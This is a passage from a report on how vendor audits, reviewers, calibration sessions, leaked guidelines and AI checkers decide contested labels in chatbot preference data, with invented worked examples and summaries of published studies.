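A client can also overrule the vendor on individual items. Scale AI's *Pro* describes a platform where a client's auditor opens a random sample of finished tasks and can approve, change or reject each one. Changes take effect immediately. If several auditors change the same item in turn, the latest version becomes the current response, and the platform keeps the earlier ones in a separate field. Under Centific's default, by contrast, the first rater's version usually survived. Under either rule, the order in which people work on a contested item decides which version stands.

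Scale does not redo every rejected task, so rejecting an item does not guarantee a new answer. It advises clients to reject work that shows a serious misunderstanding of the instructions and to add detailed comments to help its raters improve. An auditor who holds view B may sincerely believe that praise for a weak story is such a misunderstanding.

Software can also pass the auditor's view on to raters. Scale AI's *Auditing on Rapid* describes a window that appears after an audit on the company's Rapid platform and lets the auditor turn the item into training material, an example in the instructions, or a hidden gold item. With a few clicks and no discussion, an auditor who changes the answer on the short story from A to B can make B the answer raters must give to keep working.

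Scale AI's *Auditing Evaluations*, which covers another of the company's products, describes two levels of audit. The rater and both auditors must be three different people, which prevents anyone from approving their own work. This safeguard helps with a contested item only if the auditors hold different views, and even then the second auditor can overrule the first.

Meta gave an early account of such a check in its *Llama 2* paper. A team of content managers manually reviewed raters' annotations and approved those that Meta would use for training. An approved annotation had to be consistent with the conversation so far, follow the prompt's instructions, contain no writing errors, and avoid content that promoted crime, danger, abuse or sexually explicit material. Reviewers could make small changes themselves before approving an annotation, but they rejected any that needed major changes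 and wrote feedback.

Most of these criteria are fairly easy to check, and none mentions warmth or flattery. But reviewers could also edit an answer's "structure, cohesiveness and style". A content manager who found a kind word to a rejected writer excessive could plausibly delete it as a matter of style, and the chatbot would learn from the edited reply. Meta did not report how often reviewers edited or rejected answers, so outsiders can't tell whether they mostly made minor corrections. IBM's 2025 account of its own project is more informative because it includes acceptance rates for vendor and in-house raters, but it concerns answers that people can check against documents.

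### Accuracy scores at Facebook's contractors

The fullest account of audits from the workers' side comes from content moderation, a related trade in which people decide whether posts break a platform's rules. For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a vendor that moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona. Facebook told its contractors to put "accuracy" above every other measure and set a target of 95%. Accuracy meant the share of audited decisions that Facebook's own staff agreed with. The Phoenix site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s.

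A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of them, and a quality-assurance worker at Cognizant, who earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel, judged them again. Facebook employees then audited some of the quality-assurance worker's decisions. Miguel called the accuracy score "fake" because if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would count as accurate.

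The samples were also small for a score that could get someone fired. A moderator with 50 audited decisions falls below 95% at the third error. A moderator whose decisions auditors agreed with 95% of the time in the long run would still miss the target in about 46% of weeks by chance. At Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, Facebook's target was 98%. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, drawing on a later article in The Verge, reported that the site regularly missed it.

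Many of the recorded errors did not involve values. A moderator's accuracy score fell if they rightly removed a post but gave the wrong reason, and six people told Newton that they had made mistakes after seeing an outdated instruction at the top of their feed. Other cases involved rules that moderators understood but disliked. Miguel had to leave up a post saying that autistic people should be sterilised, because Facebook's policy did not protect autism the way it protected race and gender. If he had removed it, an auditor who marked him down would have been enforcing Facebook's rule, even if the rule was bad.

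Cognizant's staff also made rules of their own. Every moderator Newton asked said that managers discouraged them from taking questions to Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client. Three former moderators said that when the written standards did not explicitly forbid erotic asphyxiation, a team leader announced that images of choking were allowed unless the fingers pressed into the person's skin.

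Moderators could appeal against an error, which they called "getting the point back". The appeal went to the quality-assurance worker, and Cognizant later required a more senior contractor to approve it first. People who had lost too many points sometimes appealed to Facebook itself, which did not always answer before Cognizant fired them. A former quality-assurance worker whom Newton calls Randy said that moderators who wanted rulings changed had waited by his car and threatened him five or six times in a year, and that he had started bringing a gun to work.

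A Facebook spokesperson said these stories did not reflect the daily experience of most contractors. The interviews do not show how common each problem was, but the scoring system's basic weakness follows from how it defines accuracy. That weakness is probably worse in chatbot work, because Facebook's moderators had long written rules and a 15,000-word supplement on difficult questions, while a Lily rater has to work out what "appropriately warm" means.

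### The case for one final decision-maker

One way to stop auditors from applying different standards is to give one person the final say. Hamel Husain, who writes about testing AI products, recommends this for most teams in hamel.dev's *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?*. He calls this person a "Benevolent Dictator", an expert inside the company who sets the standard for quality, keeps it consistent and feels responsible for it. His advice is for companies studying their own product's failures, and he thinks outsourcing that work is usually a mistake.

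The argument rests partly on knowledge that people cannot fully write down. An expert who knows the product and its users will notice things that a rubric leaves out. Outside raters who lack that background may create more disagreements than they settle. If a team needs several raters, Husain suggests they label the same examples independently, discuss their differences and revise the rubric until they agree consistently.

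A vendor has good reason to want a single decision-maker at the client. In the worked example, a batch has a 78% chance of passing with one auditor and a 9% chance with another. If the client drew an auditor for each batch from the original population, 60% of whom hold view A, the batch would pass about half the time, and feedback from one auditor would often be useless for the next. A single decision-maker gives the vendor one standard to learn. It also gives raters somebody to hold responsible, especially if that person must explain each decision. *30th October 2024* (Willison, 2024) summarises an earlier post in which Husain has the expert answer yes or no to whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, and write a critique explaining why.

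A single judge may still be inconsistent. University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites Shankar and colleagues (2024) on "criteria drift", in which people refine their criteria as they grade, and some of those criteria depend on which outputs they see. An auditor who has just read twenty gushing replies may be harsher on the twenty-first. A client could measure this by putting old items back into the auditor's queue, without the earlier verdicts, and counting how many verdicts the auditor reverses.

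Scale is a more practical problem. Husain recommends studying about 100 varied examples closely, which one person can do. On OpenAI's largest projects, any final decision-maker would see only a tiny fraction of the work. Vendor staff would handle the rest by guessing what that person wants, much as the quality analyst in Buenos Aires did with the gas-station video. Their guesses would improve if the decision-maker's written critiques reached the raters.

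The case is weakest where expertise does not settle the question. Husain cites AnkiHub, which hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate its system's medical content. They know more than most people about whether a medical answer is right. An experienced editor could likewise tell whether the short story's ending is rushed, but both replies already include that criticism. Editing experience helps much less in deciding whether a chatbot should also comfort the writer.

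Someone at the client may still have the authority to decide, and a policy on praise is easier to challenge when a named employee gives reasons for it than when it comes from an unexplained majority vote. But that employee is choosing a policy, not discovering the correct answer, so the guideline should state the choice before an auditor counts departures from it as errors.

A single decision-maker can also leave the client unaware that people disagree. A merged label hides how raters split, as Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* illustrates, but if only one person judges each item, no disagreement is recorded at all. If the client picked its decision-maker at random from the worked example's original population, there would be a 40% chance of getting someone with view B. That person would choose B on about four-fifths of the contested items, and the client would have no record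 that most people preferred A.

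## How single rulings become rules for everyone

On a large job, a final decision-maker or senior reviewer sees only a small share of the items. A ruling on one item changes only that item's label unless raters learn of the ruling and apply it to similar items.

Suppose a team lead on the job in the worked example posts a message in the project's chat channel: praising a user's courage counts as flattery, so replies like B are better. Before the message, B won 13% of the contested items under a majority of three. Raters who follow the ruling now choose B with probability 0.9, whatever their own view, and the others carry on as before. If *f* is the share of raters who follow it, a rater picked at random chooses B with probability:

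p = 0.9f + 0.23(1 − f)

The table shows the result under a majority of three.

| Raters who follow the ruling | B's share of contested labels |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| A quarter | 35% |
| Half | 60% |
| Four-fifths | 86% |
| All | 97% |

A biased reviewer who corrected labels in a random third of the items moved B's share by four points, while one message that half the raters follow moves it by about 46 points.

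A ruling can reach raters by several routes. The table gives likely answers to four questions about each route. The answers are partly inferred, because vendors rarely publish their procedures.

| Route | Who writes the ruling? | Does anyone record the reasons? | Does the client see it? | Does anyone correct older labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | A team lead, a reviewer or a fellow rater | Only in the thread | Only if its staff read the channel | Rarely |
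| Edge-case list | Vendor or client staff | Sometimes, beside the example | Not always | Rarely |
| Calibration session | Whoever leads it, often with the raters | Only if somebody takes notes | Only if it attends or asks | Perhaps for the examples discussed |
| New gold item | Whoever controls the key | Often, in a short explanation | Depends on who runs the job | Rarely, though raters may get new scores |
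| Revised guideline | The client, or the vendor with its approval | Sometimes | Usually | Only if somebody pays for relabelling |

### Chat answers and edge-case lists

Chat is the quickest way for a single ruling to become a rule for everyone. Cox described Slack channels where contractors ask whether AI wrote something, and a rater could just as easily ask there whether a reply is too warm. The first person to answer may be a team lead with the authority to decide or a colleague who happened to be online, and a rater in a hurry may not check which.

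Raters can also lose access to the answers. *I Work in Hollywood*, a contractor's account of training AI, describes a project that was meant to last two months but ended without notice after about two weeks. Its Slack channels, shared documents and office hours disappeared within a couple of hours. The company may have kept copies. But a rater who wanted to know why some kinds of praise counted as flattery could no longer look it up, even though any labels based on such an answer would still be in the client's data.

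When a question keeps coming up, staff may collect the answers in a list of edge cases. Futurism, drawing on the magazine Inc., describes leaked safety guidelines from Surge AI, a vendor whose contractors have helped train chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. The guidelines pair requests that a chatbot should refuse with similar ones it may answer. It should refuse to write an essay about all gay people wanting to push an agenda, but it may tell a joke about gay people that does not insult or endanger them. It should not explain how to break into an office building, but it may describe in general terms how people avoid security and look for unsecured entrances.

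Raters probably learn faster from such pairs than from a definition, and the joke example comes with a reason. The burglary example doesn't, so it is harder to extend to new cases. The permitted answer might be acceptable because it is vague, or because the user has not asked for help with a break-in, and these two reasons would lead to different rulings for a novelist who wants a detailed method. If Lily had a list that included the short story, raters would know that B had won, but not whether the problem with A was the word "brave", the word "moving" or the decision to put praise before criticism.

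Surge AI told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, although it was last updated in July 2024. A second leaked Surge AI document, a spreadsheet of websites for raters, has a clearer link to a client's project. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* quotes Business Insider's report on it. The spreadsheet listed Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine as allowed, and The New York Times and Reddit as banned. Anthropic said it had not known about the spreadsheet and that the vendor had created it "without our involvement". Surge AI declined to comment on that point.

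If Anthropic's account is right, the vendor decided which sources everyone on the project could rely on, and the client did not know. Some of the bans may have had legal reasons, and choosing sources differs from choosing between kindness and bluntness. But a vendor could circulate a ruling on praise in the same way, and the client would be no more likely to notice.

According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed this out. Scale AI had a similar problem. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes training materials for three clients in Google Docs that anyone could open and, in some cases, edit. If any of the editable files contained instructions, an outsider could have changed the rules for every rater who used them.

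### Calibration sessions

In a calibration session, raters judge the same examples, compare their answers and try to agree on a shared reading. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) used such sessions to label 11,973 comments from news sites for six qualities, including compassion, respect and moral outrage. People can reasonably disagree about all three, so the project is closer to Lily than most labelling research is.

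The researchers first ran two pilot studies, each with 40 crowd workers. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 across the qualities in the first pilot, and from 0.12 to 0.43 in the second, after the researchers refined the definitions. Clearer wording seems to have helped, but agreement was still low.

They then hired raters through a staffing agency, at $15 an hour or more, and trained them in two small groups. In three 90-minute sessions, raters labelled examples alone and then discussed their differences with a trainer. The researchers used these discussions to rewrite definitions that were hard to apply. After training, they did not change the definitions, but one researcher kept meeting each group weekly to review agreement figures and difficult examples.

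These raters had far more say than most. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues criticise standard crowd work for isolating raters and giving them no influence over guidelines, citing Miceli and Posada's *The Data-Production Dispositif*, the study of 210 instruction documents. They report higher agreement than with traditional methods. They also found that they could see from the figures where raters disagreed but could learn the reasons only through discussion, which is a strong argument for holding such meetings on contested items.

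The weekly meetings could also produce rules that were never added to the written definitions, because discussion of hard cases continued after these had stopped changing. For example, the definition of compassion includes support for another person's feelings. If a group decided one week that "you're brave" was politeness and not support, its later labels would follow that decision, but someone who had only the definition wouldn't know about it. Higher agreement can mean that raters understand one another better or that they have given way to a forceful colleague, as one rater did in GlobalLogic's consensus meetings.

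Separate groups can settle on opposite readings. Suppose one group in the worked example adopts view A and another adopts view B, and each rater follows their group's reading nine times in ten. Two raters from the same group would agree on 82% of contested items, up from about 65% before calibration, but two raters from different groups would agree on only 18%. If the vendor gives each item to a single group, it will measure the high agreement within groups and miss the disagreement between them.

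Vendors still need to keep raters consistent, because labels drift even when nobody makes a ruling. In the hate speech experiments reported in *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), raters became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. Their labels also depended on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two.

Raters may go unpaid for calibration. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that Outlier workers from Portugal, the US, the UK, Argentina and Germany said their time in training and meetings was mostly unpaid. A rater who earns nothing during a discussion has good reason to accept the first plausible reading and get back to paid work.

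### New gold items, revised guidelines and old labels

A ruling has more force when it becomes the answer to a gold item, because raters who answer differently can lose access to the work. If the answer later changes, a platform such as Appen's can correct raters' scores, but this does not undo what some of them may already have learned from the old answer about how to label real items.

Revising the guideline is the most open way to turn a ruling into a rule, since every rater can read the new text. But the revision applies only to future work unless someone orders earlier items to be relabelled. Suppose the ruling against praise is added to the guideline after raters have finished 700 of the 1,000 contested items, and everyone follows it from then on. B wins 13% of the first 700 items and 97% of the last 300, or about 39% overall.

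A reward model that cannot distinguish the early items from the late ones would learn a mild preference for praise, scoring replies like A about 0.47 higher than replies like B. The raters' original majority favoured A much more strongly, and the new rule favours B, so the model would follow neither. B would score higher only if the ruling came before raters had finished about 56% of the items.

Correcting the first 700 labels takes a lot of work because nobody has marked which items are contested. If contested items make up a fifth of the job, somebody has to search 3,500 finished items to find those 700.

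### Rules from the client

Some rules come from the client and override whatever the raters' team has agreed. In December 2024, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google stopped letting contract workers who evaluate Gemini skip prompts outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they did not know. They could skip a prompt only if it was missing a lot of information or had harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that accuracy could suffer.

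That rule is about competence, but it could also affect value questions. A rater who felt unfit to judge a reply about someone else's religion might previously have skipped it. Under the new rule, the rater's guess is recorded as a rating, and no one will know the rater was unsure unless they read the note.

GlobalLogic's guidance of April 2025 is closer to a dispute over values. Bansal reported in the Guardian that the vendor had given Gemini raters guidance on replies that repeat a user's hate speech. Google responded that its policy had not changed. Both accounts can be true, because whoever wrote the guidance may have set a norm for repetition where the policy had none, or may only have explained how to apply an existing rule. Raters could tell which only by comparing the guidance with the full policy.

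Clients' own rulebooks can be very detailed. Willison (2025), commenting on a Reuters investigation, describes a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for staff and contractors. It allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children and give false medical information. A client's decision is therefore not necessarily better than that of a vendor's team lead. But because the rules were written down, outsiders could quote them and object once they leaked. Willison understands why Meta kept the document confidential but considers such documents some of the best descriptions of how these systems should behave.

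OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public, dated description of how the company wants its models to act. OpenAI says that the public version may leave out details and that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. One of those details could easily be whether ChatGPT should call a rejected writer brave. Raters would then have to find the answer in a confidential guide or ask.

### How far the comparison with legal precedent holds

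These rulings resemble precedent in common-law countries, where a higher court's decision in one case binds lower courts in similar cases. Both fill gaps in written rules and make treatment more consistent. Two rejected writers should not get opposite responses because different raters were working that day. Somebody also has to decide which later cases are similar enough for the ruling to apply.

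The comparison with higher courts fails when somebody disagrees with a ruling. Those courts usually publish their reasons, so a lawyer can argue that the reason for an earlier decision does not apply to a new case. A rater who knows only that response B won does not know the reason, and so cannot argue that it applies to a user with two rejection letters but not to one who has just lost a parent.

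Litigants can also often appeal to judges who took no part in the original decision. A rater's appeal may go back to the person who made the ruling, as it can with Appen's job owners and did with Cognizant's quality-assurance workers. Outsiders cannot criticise a ruling that the vendor never publishes. Buyl and colleagues' point about speed also applies, since a chat answer can affect thousands of labels before anyone has time to object.

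A subtler difference is that old labels are still used to train the reward model, alongside newer labels that contradict them, whereas a closed court case mainly affects the people involved in it. Leaving old labels unchanged is not strange in itself, since courts rarely reopen closed cases when a precedent changes.

Many of a vendor's rulings, such as whether an SUV counts as a car, don't need legal procedures like published opinions. But a ruling on praise, which is a value judgement, can come from the same team lead through the same chat channel and look just as routine.

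### AI models as checkers

An AI model can apply a ruling to every item, including those that raters finished long ago. The vendor gives the model the guideline, a set of past rulings, an item and the rater's label. The model scores the label or flags it as inconsistent with the rulings, and a person decides whether to accept the flag. This could make correcting the 700 old labels much cheaper, since a model can search 3,500 items far faster than a team of reviewers can.

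Similar arrangements have worked well on factual tasks. In a study of satellite images, Beck and co-authors found that language models could cut costs and preserve quality with less work from experts, especially when the researchers used the model's stated uncertainty. In another study, a model extracted carbon-emission figures from company reports and non-specialists adjudicated the results, which substantially reduced the need for experts. Researchers are also applying models to more debatable material. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, explore how language models can help people review hate speech, harassment and violent extremism.

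The satellite and emissions studies are good evidence for using models where a person can check the answer against an image or a document. For the short story, a person can check only whether the model followed the ruling. The model may also report high confidence that the ruling applies, so its reported confidence may not show that people disagree about the question.

People do not always correct a machine's mistakes, even when there is a right answer. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion one has already seen, can contribute to this. Beck and co-authors tested how people respond to labels presented as AI-generated, and found them less likely to correct a label when marking it wrong meant also supplying the right value. People who were more sceptical of AI judged the labels more accurately. If a reviewer can accept a model's flag with one click but must write a paragraph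 to reject it, the form favours the model's reading.

One-sided flags shift labels even without anchoring. Suppose the team lead in the worked example sends no message, and a model that applies view A's reading checks the 1,000 contested items after the original majority vote. It flags 95% of the B labels and none of the A labels, so each accepted flag changes a label from B to A.

| What the person does with the flags | B's share of contested labels afterwards |
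|---|---|
| Rejects all of them | 13.4% |
| Accepts half at random | 7.0% |
| Judges like a typical rater in the pool and accepts 77% | 3.6% |
| Accepts nine in ten | 1.9% |

Even a reviewer who tossed a coin over each flag would cut B's share of the labels almost in half, because the model never flags an A label. If the vendor gave the model view B's reading instead, and the reviewer still accepted nine flags in ten, B would end up with about 87% of the labels. Whoever chooses the rulings that go into the model's instructions could therefore decide most of the contested items without looking at any of them.

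In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling published between 2020 and 2025. They describe a shift towards having people verify labels produced by a model, and argue that this creates anchoring bias and removes human voices from the process. They also argue that some apparent consensus comes from refusing to pay people who dissent.

The review started with 30,897 conference papers. Screening left 346, and three researchers grouped the findings of these papers into themes. About three-quarters of the 346 came from three conferences that pay close attention to the social side of technology, so the selection may contain more criticism of labelling practices than a broader one would. The review supports the concern about verification, but its method cannot show how often vendors use models as checkers or how strongly the models influence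 people.

One of its examples shows how a checker could go wrong without making a technical mistake. In a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago, student raters consistently saw less aggression than community members, who flagged more posts to protect their own communities. If a vendor gave a model the students' past rulings, the model would probably mark many of the community members' labels as errors for the reviewer, even though the community members knew the neighbourhoods best.

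The document Cox obtained bars OpenAI's contractor reviewers from using AI, although OpenAI could still run its own models on the results. The rule at least requires a person to read the rating before a machine suggests what is wrong with it.

Munir and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train models on data that earlier models have checked. In the worked example, a checker that follows view A's reading leaves view B with about 2% of the contested labels. If the vendor gives the next checker past rulings drawn from that data, that checker will get about fifty examples in favour of praise for every one against.

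## Measuring who decides: guidelines, raters, quality staff or the client

The worked example shows how strongly an answer key, a reviewer or an AI checker could affect contested labels, but its numbers are invented. To find out who decides on a real job, a vendor would have to put a set of contested items through its whole process, repeat the process with one layer changed and the others held fixed, and count how many delivered labels differ. No published study seems to have run this experiment inside a vendor, though several have done something close to parts of it.

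### The layer-swapping test

Let L_i(g, r, q, c) be the label delivered for item *i* under guideline *g*, raters *r*, quality staff *q* and client *c*. If a different team, q′, replaces the quality staff, the share of the *N* items whose label changes is:

D_q = (1/N) × the number of items for which L_i(g, r, q, c) ≠ L_i(g, r, q′, c)

The vendor can use the same count for the guideline, the raters and the client. Some labels would change even if no layer did, because another three raters from the same pool might vote differently. The vendor has to repeat the process with no layer changed and subtract D₀, the share of labels that differ, from each result.

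The table applies the test to the worked example, in which a majority of three raters decides each item. The quality staff's contribution here is the entry test.

| What changes in the second run | A's share of contested labels | Labels that differ from the first run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except which raters see which items | 87% | 23% |
| 40% of applicants hold view A instead of 60% | 74% | 33% |
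| The four contested gold items have B as the answer | 28% | 66% |

Subtracting the 23% leaves 10 points for the applicants and 43 for the answer key. This fourfold gap partly reflects the size of the changes, because the second run reversed the key completely but changed the applicants only moderately. If every applicant had held view B, 79% of the labels would have differed, and the raters would have appeared to have more influence than the key. The alternatives therefore have to be realistic, such as the quality teams of two actual vendors or the raters from two actual recruitment channels.

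The layers also affect one another. Replacing the quality staff should change few labels if the guideline clearly allows praise for effort, but could change many if it only requires responses to be "appropriately warm". A thorough test would try each quality team under both guidelines.

The experiment is fairly easy to run for reviewers and adjudicators, because the vendor can show the same stored ratings to a second team that doesn't know what the first team decided. The raters' answers stay the same, so the only remaining noise comes from inconsistency in the two teams. An entry test is harder to study because changing it changes who does the rating, so the vendor has to collect new judgements.

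The vendor should also have fresh raters identify the contested items before the test starts. If it used only disputes its own staff had noticed, it would miss questions that an answer key had already settled by removing one side.

### Changing the judges

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares how different people judge the same chatbot replies. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons between replies from six models. MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, has a smaller set of comparisons that both its creators and recruited experts judged.

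Each MultiPref group has only two raters, so any disagreement within a group is a tie. The two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking rule would have decided about half of the expert labels. Jha's main results therefore cover only the items on which the two raters in each group agreed.

| Dataset | Groups compared | Items | Different label | Opposite winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
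| MultiPref | Crowdworkers and experts | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| MT-Bench | Benchmark creators and experts | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% |

The "different label" column includes items that one group called a tie. On about one item in eleven, each group was unanimous but the two groups chose opposite replies. Jha calls the MultiPref figure a floor because unanimous items are probably the easier ones. The groups disagreed about as often when one model was much better than the other as when the two were closely matched.

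But these figures lack the baseline that the layer-swapping test needs, which is how often two pairs of raters from the same pool are unanimous in opposite directions. In the worked example, this would happen on 15% of the contested items on which both pairs were unanimous. Jha does not report this rate for two pairs of crowdworkers or two pairs of experts, so an unknown part of the 9.2% is due to chance rather than a difference between crowdworkers and experts.

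The ties offer some of the best evidence on quality control. Jha found opposite winners in 2.5% of all 10,461 comparisons when a split within a group counted as a tie. With the same votes, the share was 29.8% under a rule that chose the first reply whenever either rater in the group had preferred it. Whoever sets up a labelling project has to pick such a rule, and may well give it less thought than the choice between crowdworkers and experts.

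Jha's experts were screened raters, so they did not write guidelines or correct other people's work. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, most of them then at Google Research, provide a closer match to quality staff in *DICES Dataset* (2023). Part of the dataset is 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers recruited 123 US raters, balancing age and ethnicity as far as they could, and every rater judged every conversation. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, each conversation still had 104 judgements.

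In-house trust and safety experts labelled the same conversations. They write guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations, so they do much of what a vendor's quality staff do, but for the developer. One expert labelled each conversation, and a group of five then verified the label.

The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on about 119 of the 350 conversations (34%). In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd didn't, and in 4% it was the reverse. Chance is a less likely explanation here than in Jha's study. The crowd's majority would change little if the researchers recruited another 104 people from the same groups, and careless experts would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided difference.

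The consensus rule may account for some of the gap. A single "yes" to any of 16 detailed questions made a rater's verdict on a conversation "unsafe", yet only about a third of all ratings were "unsafe". Labelling a conversation unsafe when a third of raters rated it unsafe would have flagged more conversations than a majority rule, and probably brought the crowd closer to the experts.

The 34% also doesn't measure how often the two sides had different values, because experts who write the guidelines may spot policy violations that an ordinary rater misses. The experts gave reasons for their labels, so a researcher could go through the 119 disputes and separate missed violations from conversations that both sides understood but judged differently.

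The same data would allow a small test of quality control. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but their public dataset includes the removed ratings. Anyone could restore them and count how many majority labels change. Few probably would, because each conversation has so many raters. A better test would draw random groups of three or five raters, as a vendor might, from pools with and without the removed raters.

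### Changing the instructions

The hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues changed only the guideline, and agreement rose sharply when raters had detailed criteria. This shows that a guideline can increase agreement, but not how many final labels it changes. If 20 raters split 11 to 9 under one guideline and vote 20 to 0 under another, the majority label stays the same if they all side with the original 11 and changes if they all side with the original 9.

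Labels did change in an experiment that Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues reported in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023). They invented four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for apartment buildings and a comment policy for an online forum. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or texts and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

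One group did not see the rule. Its members ticked which of the three features each item had, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if a person ticked any of them. Another group read the rule, said whether each item broke it and then selected the reasons. Twenty people in each group judged every item, giving 40,000 judgements per group for each rule.

The two methods are logically equivalent, but people found fewer violations when they had to say that someone had broken a rule. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. The share was 63% for meals on which at least a fifth of the first group's judgements disagreed with the rest.

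Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the second group judged differently because it knew the setting, since a skirt that is short for an office may not be short for a party. They told a third group the setting but not the rule, and its judgements still differed from the rule-based ones. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone, but they did not test that explanation directly.

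A project like Lily could run into the same effect. Raters could tick a box if a reply contains excessive praise, and software could then mark the reply as breaking the flattery rule. Or raters could read the rule and decide whether the reply breaks it. If people are as lenient with chatbots as they are with dog owners, the second form will find fewer violations and allow more praise. Whoever designs the form chooses between the two, possibly without realising that the choice affects a question of value. However, the experiment used short rules and mostly pictures, and its smallest item-level effect was on text.

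This report is most concerned with quality staff, the layer with the least experimental evidence. None of these studies varied a vendor's quality staff. The Centific audit examined a vendor's own records, but the disputes in them were mostly about where a name or phone number begins and ends. Miceli and colleagues watched quality staff settle open questions but did not count how many labels would have differed under another team.

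### Do models inherit the adjudicator's outlook?

Looking back on twenty years of building Arabic language datasets, Zaghouani (2026) writes in *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* that systems trained on adjudicated labels learn to replicate "the adjudicator's demographic perspective", even if the guidelines called for neutrality.

This comes from experience with hate-speech data, where Arabic speakers from different countries and with different politics often disagreed sincerely about whether a statement was offensive. Zaghouani had learned on earlier grammar projects to treat disagreement as a mistake that better guidelines and adjudication could fix, but came to think that this destroyed the most important information in the data. This account persuasively explains why adjudication can be the wrong tool, but it doesn't measure what a model learns from an adjudicator.

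Zaghouani cites two studies of English to support the claim about models. According to Röttger and colleagues' summary, Sap and colleagues (2019) found racial bias in hate-speech labels and showed that more targeted instructions reduced the bias without eliminating it. Davidson and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on existing Twitter datasets and found that they flagged posts in African American English more often. Together, these studies are good evidence that raters' backgrounds and instructions affect labels, and that bias in labels can reach a model. Neither study gave the same disputed items to different adjudicators and then compared the resulting models.

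The word "adjudicator" adds to the confusion because it suggests that one person settles the dispute, whereas Zaghouani describes the standard procedure as adjudication by majority vote. A model trained on such labels would learn the majority's outlook. An individual adjudicator's outlook is probably a bigger concern, because one person can be much less typical than a majority.

The worked example illustrates how much one person could influence the labels. Suppose two raters from the filtered pool judge each contested item, and an adjudicator decides only when they disagree, which happens on about 35% of the items. The share of A labels would be 91% if the adjudicator holds view A and 66% if the adjudicator holds view B. A reward model that could not tell the items apart would score replies like A about 2.34 higher than replies like B in the first case and 0.68 higher in the second.

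Despite this large difference, both models still prefer reply A, including the one whose adjudicator preferred B. Each model reflects both the adjudicator's view and the views of the raters, who settled nearly two-thirds of the items before the adjudicator saw any. The word "replicate" would be more accurate if the adjudicator reviewed every item or if their rulings became instructions for the raters.

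Jha had three openly available language models judge MultiPref comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models largely on crowdworkers' preferences, but could not check because the origin of the training data is unknown. The models were also inconsistent, reversing their preference on 24% to 45% of items, depending on the model, when the two replies swapped places.

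### Deciding or passing on a decision

If a vendor ran the layer-swapping test and found that its reviewers changed a third of the contested labels, the reviewers might still have been applying the client's instructions rather than their own judgement. In the DICES data, for example, reviewers who faithfully applied the views of Google's safety experts would overrule the crowd on 34% of the conversations, but Google would have made every one of those decisions.

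This objection is strong where clients answer questions promptly and explain their answers, but weaker where quality staff have to guess, as they did in Buenos Aires.

A vendor could test the objection by having two quality teams rule on the same contested items without consulting each other. Both would have the guideline and all the client's earlier answers. Someone with authority at the client would then rule on the items without seeing the teams' answers. If both teams nearly always matched the client, they would be passing on its wishes successfully.

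Suppose instead that each team matched the client on 80% of the items. If each item had two possible answers and the teams departed from the client's view independently, they would agree with each other on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the items. If they actually agreed on 95%, they would both differ from the client on 17.5% of the items, which would be good evidence that the vendor has a standard the client does not share. If they agreed on only about 68%, the labels would depend heavily on which team got the item.

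The client's representative, like any single judge, may also be inconsistent. The vendor's staff then have no consistent client preference to follow, so they make the decisions themselves, even if they don't intend to.

### How much of the data is contested

Quality control matters less if contested items are rare, but at first sight they look common. *Diverging Preferences* found that raters disagreed about the better reply on 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting disagreements that involved only ties and slight preferences. On 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, each reply had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

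Most of these disagreements were not about values in the sense used here, since a preference for short answers, for example, is not a moral position. The researchers examined samples from both datasets and allowed several causes per item. Length was a cause of 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting was a cause of 20% and 32%, and an unclear request of 20% and 22%. Plain errors contributed to only 14% and 24%, which suggests that dissenting raters were usually not careless.

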